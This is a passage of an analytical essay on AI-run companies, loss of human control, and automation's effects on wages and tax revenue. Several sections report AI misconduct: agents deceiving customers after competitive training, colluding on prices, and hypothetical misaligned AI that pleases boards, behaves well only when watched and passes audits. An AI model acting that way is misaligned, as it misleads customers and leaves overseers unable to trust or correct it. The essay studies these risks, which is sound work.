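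If an A-corp caused harm, it would pay from its own assets. Its owners would normally lose only their stake, but courts could make them pay more if they gave the A-corp too little capital, used it to hide fraud or told it to break the law. Someone who negligently built a harmful AI could also be liable. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps, but would reconsider if too many victims went unpaid as a result.

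They expect the A-corp to solve the second problem through incentives. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the threat of a fine gives it a reason to obey the law even if it doesn't care about the law. It also has a reason to share control only with AI systems that want the same thing, because others might waste the money or incur fines. A-corps that share control with the wrong systems would run out of money and close.

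This is market selection again, and it still favours A-corps that pursue their goals effectively, whether or not people would approve of those goals. A fine also deters an AI only if the AI expects to get caught. The register would make it easier to catch, but an AI could still hide what it did under a valid signature.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to use A-corps voluntarily, since criminals and some of their customers prefer to stay anonymous. They want governments to eventually require an A-corp for AI agents that act in public, and to make businesses check for one, as banks check customers' identities. These rules are also part of their answer to LoPucki, who wanted to ban companies run by algorithms. A company could register somewhere with lax rules, but it would still need customers and computing power, and a country as large as the United States could deny it both.

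One objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. Successful A-corps would accumulate wealth, and AI systems could end up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI developers instead. Governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical industries, or let only those with a good record grow large.

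The comparison with a few rich developers is fair, but A-corps could still speed up the loss of control. Making AI-run companies easy to set up, with limited liability as an incentive, would probably lead to more of them. The rest of the reply depends on governments staying able and willing to act, which people who worry about gradual disempowerment doubt. The register would at least make it easier for governments to act. With a good one, they would know which companies AI was running and who owned them, whereas in Critch's Production Web, auditors lose track of the companies' money.

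### What a human director would change

A requirement for one human director would hardly affect competition. If an AI-run insurer with $50 million in annual revenue had to pay a director $200,000 a year, it would spend 0.4% of its revenue. If it could undercut its rivals by 10% without a director, it could still undercut them with one. The requirement matters more for control, because a director with the power and knowledge to stop the AI might prevent a disaster.

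Under Delaware's draft, the human role could become very small. Only companies and other organisations can apply to the sandbox, so the owner of an AIC would be another company. That company has to name a human representative, but the representative doesn't have to approve the AI's decisions. The owner could be an LLC with a thousand powerless members, as in Bayern's example. The sandbox committee could turn down such an applicant, but if Delaware later opened AICs to everyone, there might be no committee to review applicants.

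People have more reason to supervise an AI if they are personally responsible for it. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue that AI can take over a task while the responsibility stays where it was, especially if the work is hard to check and nobody else can take the blame. For instance, an accountant who signs a company's audit could lose a licence if it is wrong. Similarly, Argentina's promoter, who would have unlimited liability, has a much stronger reason to watch the AI than the protected owner of an AIC. But unlimited liability means little to someone with no money, and companies might choose promoters who have none. Limiting each person to a few companies would make the role harder to sell.

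Governments could go further and require people to make certain decisions themselves, such as whom to dismiss or which insurance claims to reject. That would turn a fully AI-run company into a mixed one. It would also cost the company much more than requiring only a signature, so founders would have a stronger reason to register elsewhere. A rule is harder to avoid if it applies wherever a company does business. Under Delaware's ban on AI doctors, for example, a company that treats patients there needs licensed people even if it is registered in another state.

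## Whether owners could keep an AI-run company working for them

Reserving decisions for people helps only if those people understand what the company is doing. Premise 5 of the argument is that owners would gradually lose this understanding and, with it, control of the company.

*What fully automated firms will look like* is mostly enthusiastic about such companies, but it sees a problem in keeping them working for their owners. It predicts that AI managers would know everything that happens in the company, while shareholders would still know almost nothing. It expects the principal-agent problem to disappear among the AI workers, because copies of one chief executive would all work for the company's profit.

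Shareholders have always known less than managers about what their company is doing. In a human-led company, though, people with different interests each know part of it. An accountant may refuse to approve false figures, and an unhappy employee may talk to a journalist. If every worker is a copy of the chief executive, nobody inside may have a reason to warn the owners. The shared goals that keep workers from acting against the chief executive could therefore make it harder for owners to find out when the company is acting against them.

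*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 theory, which divides the cost of delegating into three parts: what owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on proving trustworthy, and the loss that remains because the manager still makes different decisions than the owners would have. On this account, an AI has no interests of its own, but the loss remains, partly because its instructions have gaps. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. An AI also acts on information that its owner never sees and might have rejected, such as a claim on a supplier's website. The assumption that AI has no interests of its own may be too optimistic, since training could give it aims that nobody intended.

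Loyalty wouldn't be enough to keep an AI-run company working for its owners either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. In the standard theory, an owner who knows everything the manager knows can write a contract that gets good work even from a selfish manager. But if the two have different information, a manager who wants exactly what the owner wants can still do something the owner would have forbidden.

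Owners can oversee an AI manager in ways that wouldn't work on a person. They can test it in a thousand invented situations before appointing it, record every message it sends, and have another developer's model check its work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that this may not be enough, because even full access to an AI's internal states might not reveal its intentions, and monitoring costs money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that the usual legal and economic remedies might not work on AI. For example, a bonus paid in shares gives no incentive to a manager that isn't motivated by money.

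Under company law, much of the responsibility for keeping an AI-run company working for its owners falls to the board. According to *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), directors must make sure that AI agents stay "on task" and don't harm the company or the public. But the paper sets aside agents that go rogue, the case that matters most for premise 5.

### Why a loyal company would stop serving its owners

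Paul Christiano questioned this part of the Production Web story in 2021, in the comments on Critch's post. He agreed that a company loyal to its shareholders would automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but he didn't see when it would start using its resources against the shareholders. In the story, the companies still manage to get factories and electricity when people are running out of food and oxygen. He argued that companies that worked for people would put the same effort into securing food. He also asked why a loyal AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

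Critch replied that the board would have told it not to. In this scenario, the board at first meets regularly with the AI to correct its course. These meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this. Every board would like all the others to slow down, but they fail to agree, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

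Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented figures for one company's yearly profit, and its rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival keeps its check-ins | Rival drops them |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its check-ins | $10 million | $4 million |
| Company drops them | $13 million | $6 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more without check-ins. Both companies therefore drop them, and each earns $6 million instead of $10 million.

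The dilemma arises only if a company doesn't bear most of the harm from its own carelessness. Suppose an unsupervised AI also makes bad deals that cost its owners $5 million a year. Dropping the check-ins would then bring in $8 million instead of $10 million if the rival kept its own, and $1 million instead of $4 million if the rival dropped them, so the board would keep them in either case. Critch's mechanism explains harm to outsiders, or harm that comes much later, better than it explains why shareholders would let an AI ruin them.

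Christiano responded that Critch had described a badly misaligned AI. Standard examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include an AI that keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further and further from what the board really wants, and an AI that behaves well only when somebody can check.

Another commenter thought the two might disagree mainly about how difficult the check-ins are. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, an AI that needed them would be only slightly misaligned. If a check-in required a large fraction of the effort it took to train the AI, Christiano's description would fit better.

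Some checks needn't slow the company down. Suppose 1% of an AI's decisions break one of the board's rules. If the board's staff review 300 past decisions at random each quarter, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the AI never has to wait for them. But this only helps if the reviewers recognise the violation, the AI's records are accurate, and the damage can still be reversed, which it may not be if the AI decided to release a toxic chemical three months earlier.

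A company can also raise its share price without serving its shareholders' interests. One commenter gave the example of an investor whose shares rise because the company saves money by polluting the place where the investor lives. Human managers cause this problem too, but an owner who instructs an AI only to maximise the share price may get a higher price at the expense of their other interests.

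### What it costs to keep serving people

Christiano also argued that companies and investors who care about people would lose very little ground to those who don't. If most of the world reinvested 99% of its income, while one group reinvested 95% and spent the rest on living well, he estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The group would still be about 5,000 times richer, which should be more than enough to keep people safe and comfortable.

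This calculation assumes that both groups earn the same return on what they invest. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but he expected companies that ignored human values to grow faster early on. If they grew by 20% a year and more careful companies grew by 10%, the careful companies' relative size would halve every eight years. If the careful companies grew by 18%, each halving would take about 41 years. Neither Critch nor Christiano had data on how large the difference in growth would be.

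Critch described how such an advantage could spread. Two cultures want to preserve human values, but a group within one of them starts to care only about efficiency and builds fully automated companies. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders. The other culture has to copy these companies or fall behind, and the parts of both economies devoted only to production then work together more easily than the two cultures do.

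Christiano asked for a concrete example of this cooperation. American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product might both want to produce more, but an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose business. Competition should therefore eliminate companies that sacrifice profit to help production elsewhere. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. That is possible, but it is an ordinary business deal that would also benefit shareholders.

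They didn't resolve the disagreement. At the time, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that such a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century, compared with the 50% he gave for the gradual route in 2024.

### A million small errors

Critch preferred to think of alignment as a matter of degree, and objected to treating it as something an AI either has or lacks. He warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴), whereas 1 would still be 1.

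The table uses 0.9999 as the result of each of a million decisions. The arithmetic is correct, but whether it describes a company depends on what happens after an error.

| What happens to errors | Result |
|---|---|
| Each decision keeps 99.99% of the alignment left by the one before, and nobody corrects the AI | Almost no alignment remains |
| The same, but a check after every 1,000 decisions fully restores alignment | It never falls below 90% |
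| The same, but each check repairs only half of the loss | It never falls below about 83% |
| One decision in 10,000 is bad, but it doesn't affect later ones | About 100 bad decisions and 999,900 good ones |
| One decision in 10,000 causes an irreversible disaster | A disaster is practically certain |

Most business errors are like those in the fourth row. If an AI insurer wrongly rejects a claim, the customer can appeal, and the mistake doesn't make the insurer more likely to get the next claim wrong. Errors could build up if each version of the AI trained the next one and passed on its own slight misunderstandings. Even fairly poor checks would limit this drift, as long as somebody could still tell what the company was originally supposed to do.

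Critch's comparison works best for irreversible mistakes and for companies that have stopped correcting their AI. He expects competition to make companies stop, so his argument depends much more on boards dropping their check-ins than on the gap between 0.9999 and 1. He also considered whether a well-aligned AI would correct itself and move closer to perfect alignment, but he doubted it would unless it started out very close.

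Christiano didn't object to measuring alignment by degree. He thought the systems in the story would still score low, because they could do much better for their owners, knew it and didn't care.

### Better AI or better agreements

The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. If the AI systems are misaligned, researchers should learn to build ones that do what their owners want. If the main problem is that companies can't agree to slow down, even excellent alignment won't solve it, so researchers should work on how AI systems, companies and governments can bargain and hold one another to their promises.

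Critch thought that one more researcher would do more good by working on bargaining than on alignment. He argued that technology companies already have a strong reason to make their AI do what they want, whereas nobody makes much money from helping rivals agree. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that business incentives might not be enough. He argued that many customers would be satisfied with an AI that appeared to do a good job, pleased the board and passed its audits, and that a misaligned AI could do all of this.

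Another commenter asked why well-aligned AI systems wouldn't work out the agreements themselves. An AI chief executive that foresaw a disaster could propose a deal to its rivals, which might be looking for one too. This is a reason to work on alignment first, but only if the AI is good at bargaining before the race has gone too far.

Some researchers have begun working on bargaining directly. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tests ways to make an AI respond to threats against something its owner cares little about as if they were threats against the owner's interests. This could limit the owner's losses if negotiations fail and the other side carries out its threat, but it wouldn't get a hundred boards to keep their check-ins.

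The diagnoses also lead to different predictions. A misaligned AI should sometimes fail its owner even in a company with no competitors. If failed bargaining is the problem, AI that behaves well on its own should behave worse under competition. Several experiments have tested how competition affects AI behavior.

### How competition affects honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. In the sales test, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, based on a real Amazon description. Another AI played 20 customers, who each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers had thought. The researchers ran similar tests with election candidates and news stories.

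Afterwards, a larger model checked the pitches and posts for false or misleading claims.

| Share of misleading messages | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained with text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
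| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Misconduct, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one pitch for a watch case, a trained model said the case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

Some of these effects are smaller than the headline figures suggest. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different methods of training Llama. The method that gained 6.3 percentage points in head-to-head contests raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the one that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. The 14.0% rise is also only about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's false claims on social media nearly tripled, which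 is much stronger evidence.

Dishonesty and success also didn't always increase together. After training on winning pitches, Qwen misled customers more often, but its sales barely rose. Llama became more popular on social media while making fewer false claims.

El and Zou tested one of their results on people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But nobody in the experiment could return a disappointing product, leave a bad review or sue. A real company that lied about its watch cases might lose customers later, so lying would probably help it less than it did in the experiment.

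Other simulations also suggest that competition can reward dishonesty. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid against one another, learned from the results and drifted towards deception without being instructed to. This simulation, too, may not capture the long-term value of a good reputation. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) classified emails between competing agents in Vending-Bench Arena and found misconduct, mostly false claims, in 12.6% of them (*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*).

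Marketplaces can make lying less profitable. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues for designing penalties into the platform, whereas most earlier research either documented dishonest AI or tried to change the model. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested warrants that back up sellers' claims as a safeguard. They almost eliminated deception when sellers were under pressure from higher fees or debt, but in a price war deception was about as common as in markets that relied on reputation alone. This supports Critch's concern that safeguards weaken when competition is fierce, although it comes from one simulation.

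In all of these experiments, the AI harmed customers or trading partners, not its owner. El and Zou's models won customers, which is what they had been rewarded for. The results are therefore poor evidence that AI-run companies would turn against their shareholders, but they do show how little shareholders might notice, since the sales figures would only improve. To reliably detect a rise in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, an owner would have to check roughly 36,000 pitches from each version of the model.

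### AI sellers that keep prices high

AI agents working for rival companies don't always compete hard on price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival companies over 300 rounds. Each copy could see past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself, but it couldn't communicate with the other. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The experiment was run 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices usually rose well above the competitive level, which is the price sellers would settle on if each maximised its own profit in a single round. With one set of instructions, profits came close to those of a monopoly.

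Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference to prices. GPT-4 set lower prices when the instructions mentioned that a company usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor, even though this was not new information for GPT-4. An owner could therefore raise or lower prices for thousands of customers without meaning to.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a similar market with four sellers, which illustrates why companies would keep prices high. Each unit costs 1 to make. Each company earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. If one company cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond with a price war that lowers everyone's earnings to 0.08, it loses 0.12 in every round that follows, so after two such rounds it has lost more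 than it gained from the price cut.

Fish and colleagues found that fear of price wars partly explained the agents' high prices. They went back to earlier points in the experiment, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran it from there. The agent then set much higher prices. The paper's main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. An owner could investigate an AI manager in the same way, which is impossible with a human one. Asking the AI for its reasons would be less reliable, because a model's explanation doesn't always match how it reached its decision.

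Later experiments have shown that these high prices are often fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and varied the sellers' patience. Patient sellers had instructions to care about long-term profit, while short-sighted ones cared mainly about the present.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
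|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two sellers with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Real companies usually differ in their goals and data, and many have more than four competitors, so high prices may be less common than the first experiment suggested. But prices were highest with three sellers, and differences in model size hardly mattered. Customers could therefore still face high prices in a market with a few large AI-run companies.

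The choice of model can matter more than the number of sellers. Lee used the cheapest models from four developers, with as little reasoning as each allowed. When all four companies used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. With Gemini they captured 72%, and with DeepSeek 24%. Four companies using GPT captured none, because they set prices so high that they lost too many customers. When each company used a different model, collusion was weaker than the average for single-model markets. Other mixtures didn't reliably weaken collusion, and adding Gemini, which tended to start with high prices, strengthened it.

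The same model can behave differently depending on how a company sets it up. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Older pricing algorithms usually end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language models kept prices high when they chose a new price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. When they received only a summary and set a range of prices every 25 rounds, their prices moved towards the competitive level. A board that only approved the model and read its instructions would miss this difference.

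High prices can raise owners' profits, so these results don't show AI working against its owners either. The danger to owners is legal, because they could face an investigation over a pricing strategy that nobody at the company chose or knew about. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The experiments also bear on whether AI-run companies could agree to slow down. Critch expected AI systems to succeed at bargaining over simple goals, such as producing more, and to fail over complicated ones, such as protecting what people value. The price experiments fit the first prediction, since profit is easy to measure and each seller can see at once when another cuts its price. Check-ins are much harder to observe from outside. When Keppo and colleagues gave one seller less market data than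 the other, most of the price increase disappeared. Boards that agreed to keep their check-ins would probably need a way to verify that their rivals were doing the same, such as an inspector with access to every company's records.

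## Wages, consumer demand and public revenue

Owners could keep complete control of their AI-run companies while most other people grew poorer. Premise 6 is that wages, consumer demand and public revenue would fall as these companies spread. The three don't have to fall together, because profits can keep an economy growing after wages have shrunk.

### Why companies would automate too much

When a company lays off workers, other companies lose sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows how this demand externality can lead companies to automate more than is good for their own profits.

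In their model, an industry has *N* identical companies with *L* jobs each, and every company chooses the fraction of its jobs to automate, α. A worker costs *w* and AI costs *c*, so automating a job saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income in the industry. Those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their old income from new work or benefits. Each automated job therefore costs the industry this much in sales:

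ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The companies share the loss equally. Compared with automating nothing, a company's profit changes by

L(sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2)

where ᾱ is the average level of automation in the industry. The last term is the cost of fitting AI into the business, which rises as the company moves on to harder jobs. A company acting alone earns the most at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. Together, the companies would earn the most at α = (s − ℓ)/k.

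Suppose each company has 1,000 jobs that pay $100,000 a year, and AI costs $30,000 per job. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of any lost pay. Each automated job then saves its company $70,000 and reduces the industry's sales by $35,000. Let *k* be $100,000, so that the cost of fitting AI into one more job rises by $1,000 for each additional 1% of jobs automated.

If the companies cooperated, they would stop after automating 35% of jobs. At that point, automating one more job would save $70,000 but cost $35,000 in integration and $35,000 in lost sales across all the companies. If two companies each act alone, each bears only $17,500 of the lost sales, so it continues to 52.5%. With ten companies, each bears $3,500 and continues to 66.5%.

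| | Jobs automated | Extra profit per company | Income of its current and former workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | – | $100 million |
| Companies cooperate | 35% | $6.1 million | $75.5 million |
| Two companies | 52.5% | $4.6 million | $63.3 million |
| Ten companies | 66.5% | $1.2 million | $53.5 million |

More competition makes the result worse because each company bears less of the damage it does. A monopolist would stop automating at 35%. More productive AI can also make the result worse. If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, each company expects to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out once they have all automated.

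Companies can even end up losing money by automating. Suppose AI costs $80,000 per job and nothing to integrate. Automating a job then saves a company $20,000 and costs the industry $35,000, but each of the two companies bears only half of that loss, $17,500. Each therefore automates all 1,000 of its jobs and ends up $15 million a year worse off than if neither had automated.

### Why agreements fail and which policies work

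In the ten-company example, everyone would gain from an agreement to stop automating at 35%. But a company that broke it and went to 66.5% would earn about $5 million more a year, and the other nine would lose about $10 million between them. Each company would gain from automating more whatever the others did, so talks wouldn't change its decision. Rivals also can't easily see how much of a company's work AI does, and by the time they find out, the layoffs may be hard to reverse. An agreement among only five of the ten would help somewhat, since its members would stop at 52.5% while the rest went to 66.5%.

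Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare this with several policies.

| Policy | Effect on excess automation in the model |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | None, though people have more to live on |
| Tax on profits | None, because the most profitable level of automation stays the same |
| Shares for workers | Reduces it, because workers spend part of the profits |
| Retraining or wage insurance | Reduces it, and would end it if workers recovered all their lost income |
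| Tax on each automated job | Ends it, if set at the right level |

The right tax per job equals the sales that a company's decision costs its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is $17,500 with two companies and $31,500 with ten. If the government spent the revenue on retraining, laid-off workers would recover more of their income and the tax could fall over time.

This tax is easier to apply when an existing company automates its own jobs than when a new AI-run company takes business from companies with employees. An insurer that automates 665 jobs has old payroll records, but a new insurer that never employed anyone has no layoffs to tax. Officials would have to estimate how many people would otherwise have done its work. Taxing only layoffs would give fully AI-run newcomers an advantage over companies with employees. Companies might also move their automation abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas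 suggest international coordination or a charge at the border.

### Whether owners' spending can replace workers' spending

The trap looks less serious if we count goods instead of money. In the basic model, AI produces as much as the workers it replaces, and companies sell all of it at whatever price buyers will pay. "Lost sales" therefore means lower prices, which let people who still have jobs buy more. The model also leaves out the spending of AI suppliers' employees and shareholders, who receive the money that companies pay for AI.

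The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Dropping this assumption doesn't help the industry much. With ten companies, if owners spend half their profits there, the paper's formula gives 64% automation instead of 66.5%.

In the economy as a whole, money that leaves one industry usually goes to another. The table shows an imaginary economy that produces $100 billion of goods a year, before and after automation cuts wages from $60 billion to $10 billion.

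| Spending, in billions | Before | After, if owners invest | After, if owners hold money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| By workers | $60 | $10 | $10 |
| By owners, on themselves | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| By owners, on new equipment | $20 | $70 | $40 |
| Total | $100 | $100 | $70 |

If owners invest what they used to pay in wages, total demand doesn't fall, but companies sell fewer groceries and more data centres. Demand collapses only if owners neither spend nor invest the money.

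In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas discussed a scenario from the firm Citrini Research in which white-collar layoffs shrink the economy. Imas accepted that rapid automation could cause a lot of unemployment. But for the economy to shrink while its technology improved, owners would have to reach a firm limit on what they wanted to buy and also refuse to invest, which Imas thought very unlikely. A short slump seems more plausible, because people cut their spending as soon as they lose their jobs, while a data centre can take years to plan and build.

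An economy could therefore keep growing on demand from owners and trade between companies. The richest people already leave most of their wealth in companies that reinvest it. The economist Phil Trammell, who joined the interview, expects people who never tire of accumulating capital to save the most and eventually own most of the capital. The result would be much like Scott Alexander's ascended economy, in which mines and factories multiply but hardly anyone benefits, though in this case the owners would have chosen it.

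### What happens to wages when machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Automation lets machines do more tasks, which leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. Investment adds machines, which makes people more valuable as long as some tasks still need them. The model measures capital, *K*, so that one unit does as much work as one worker on any task that machines can do. If machines can do a fraction Φ of all tasks, *L* workers earn more than the same number of units of capital only while

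K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

When machines can do 80% of tasks, the economy needs more than four units of capital per worker to keep wages above this level. It needs more than nine units at 90% and more than 99 at 99%, and at 100% no amount of investment is enough.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise, while output grows about 2% a year |
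| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |
| Full automation in 20 years | Everything | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | Everything | They collapse after about 3 years |

With full automation, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The paper's formula and starting values imply that wages end up about 64% lower than they began and stay there. In the burst scenario, the collapse in wages isn't permanent, but a worker could lose a house in much less than nine years.

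*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result for an economy that runs on computing power. If $4 of computing can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, nobody will pay a bookkeeper more than $4 an hour. The cost of computing also limits wages in the jobs that AI leaves to people, because companies would automate those too if wages rose above it.

Since computing power keeps growing and wages don't, workers' share of national income falls towards zero. Suppose all the workers in a country can do as much work as 100 units of computing power. If the country also has 100 units of computing power, workers receive at most half of national income. If it has 9,900, they receive at most 1%. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of earlier research, also finds that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower workers' share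 of income.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that total wages would be no lower than before AI. If they were lower, workers could set up a zone without AI and earn their old wages there. Wages do fall in Korinek and Suh's model, because it has a different starting point. Restrepo's economy starts with no computing power, so people do everything. Korinek and Suh's workers start with plenty of machines that are useless without them, which raises their pay. Full automation takes away that advantage, and their wages fall to what they would earn if machines could do nothing.

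So wages could fall far below today's level and still meet Restrepo's guarantee. The guarantee fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land and energy, because people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AI would help supply more of both.

The effect on families depends on what they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all income to go to capital eventually. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely. Trammell and Patel accept the usual objection that, in the past, investment by the rich raised wages, because more hammers made each hammer less useful and each pair of hands more valuable. If robots can use the hammers, investment no longer raises wages in this way. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in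 debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Poorer families with some wealth hold much of it in their homes, which contribute little to an automated economy.

### New work, and a wage too low to live on

David George, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" in an essay reported by Fortune (2026). The firm invests in AI companies, but his argument is an old one. People who expect mass unemployment often assume that the amount of work is fixed. Imas gave the example of the economist David Ricardo, who feared in the early nineteenth century that machines would leave workers without jobs. Machines did take those jobs, yet in 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age with a job was close to its record high. Goods had become cheaper, and people spent the savings on services.

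New jobs can still pay less than the old ones. Telephone companies replaced their operators over about twenty years, and many of the operators found only lower-paid work.

People may also keep jobs that customers prefer a person to do. In an experiment by Imas and colleagues, people offered much more for a one-off art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell a lot, while offers for the AI print didn't change. Some of the extra value therefore seems to come from a connection with one artist, which is hard to sell to millions of customers.

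Trammell doubts that such work would keep the labour share high. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that people with enough horses, yogurt and yurts would spend the rest of their money on singers. But machines gave people thousands of new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny.

The most general reason to expect that people will keep working is comparative advantage, the principle that two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system with a robot costs $10 an hour and can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in that time. A person can produce one report or one meal an hour. By cooking a meal, the person saves the AI six minutes, enough to write ten reports. A company may therefore benefit from hiring the person as a cook.

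But the AI can cook a meal for $1, so the company won't pay the cook more than $1 an hour. If food, rent and heating cost $3 for each hour worked, the cook has a job but can't live on it. If the AI's cost halves, the most the cook can earn falls to 50 cents an hour. Cheaper AI would also make many goods cheaper, but rent could rise if data centres and robot factories compete for land. Comparative advantage makes trade possible but doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the 14-person economy described earlier, some specialists kept their jobs only because they cost about a quarter as much as an AI copy.

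Even the $1 job may not exist. Patel argued in the interview, and Trammell agreed, that people would be hard to fit into production designed for AI, which may work thousands of times faster. If instructing the cook and checking the meals cost $2 an hour, the company wouldn't hire the cook even for free.

### What governments lose when wages shrink

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government collected about $4.9 trillion. About 49% came from individual income tax, 35% from payroll taxes on wages and 11% from corporate income tax.

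If wages fell by a fifth and nothing else changed, payroll taxes would bring in a fifth less, a loss of 7% of all federal revenue. Lower individual income tax would take away about another 7%, on the rough assumption that 70% of that tax comes from wages. Corporate tax revenue would have to more than double to make up for both losses.

Tax on higher profits would replace part of the lost tax on wages. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each earn $80,000 a year. At an average income tax rate of 11%, the company and its workers pay about $2.1 million a year in federal income and payroll taxes on those wages. If the company replaces the workers with AI that costs $2 million a year, it saves about $6.6 million, including its own payroll taxes. At the 21% corporate rate, it owes about $1.4 million in tax on that saving. The AI supplier may also pay some tax on its profit.

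The government could receive much less than this. If rivals force the company to pass the whole saving on to customers, it has no extra profit to tax. If it spends the money on more computers, it can usually deduct their full cost from its taxable profit straight away. Revenue could therefore fall most where AI-run companies compete fiercely or reinvest everything to grow.

Governments would need money to support people who lost their jobs, and the savings from automation might not cover it. If AI costs $75,000 a year and replaces a worker who earned $80,000, it saves only $5,000 a year. Trammell thinks this would be a narrow case, because AI that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy much richer.

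### Taxing automation, capital or computing

| Policy | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on automated jobs | Discourages excess layoffs | Hard to apply to companies that never had employees |
| Tax on capital | Covers the income that replaces wages | Investors can build elsewhere |
| Tax on computing | Covers AI-run companies whatever their history | Also makes useful AI more expensive |
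| Public ownership stakes | The public's income grows with the companies | Someone has to choose which companies to own |

Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They admit that taxing capital would harm growth more than it does now, because growth would come from investment in machines. The tax would also be harder to collect. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would then hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, but after a year at 100%. Companies that didn't need workers could also build their factories almost anywhere, so Trammell and Patel think such a tax needs international coordination.

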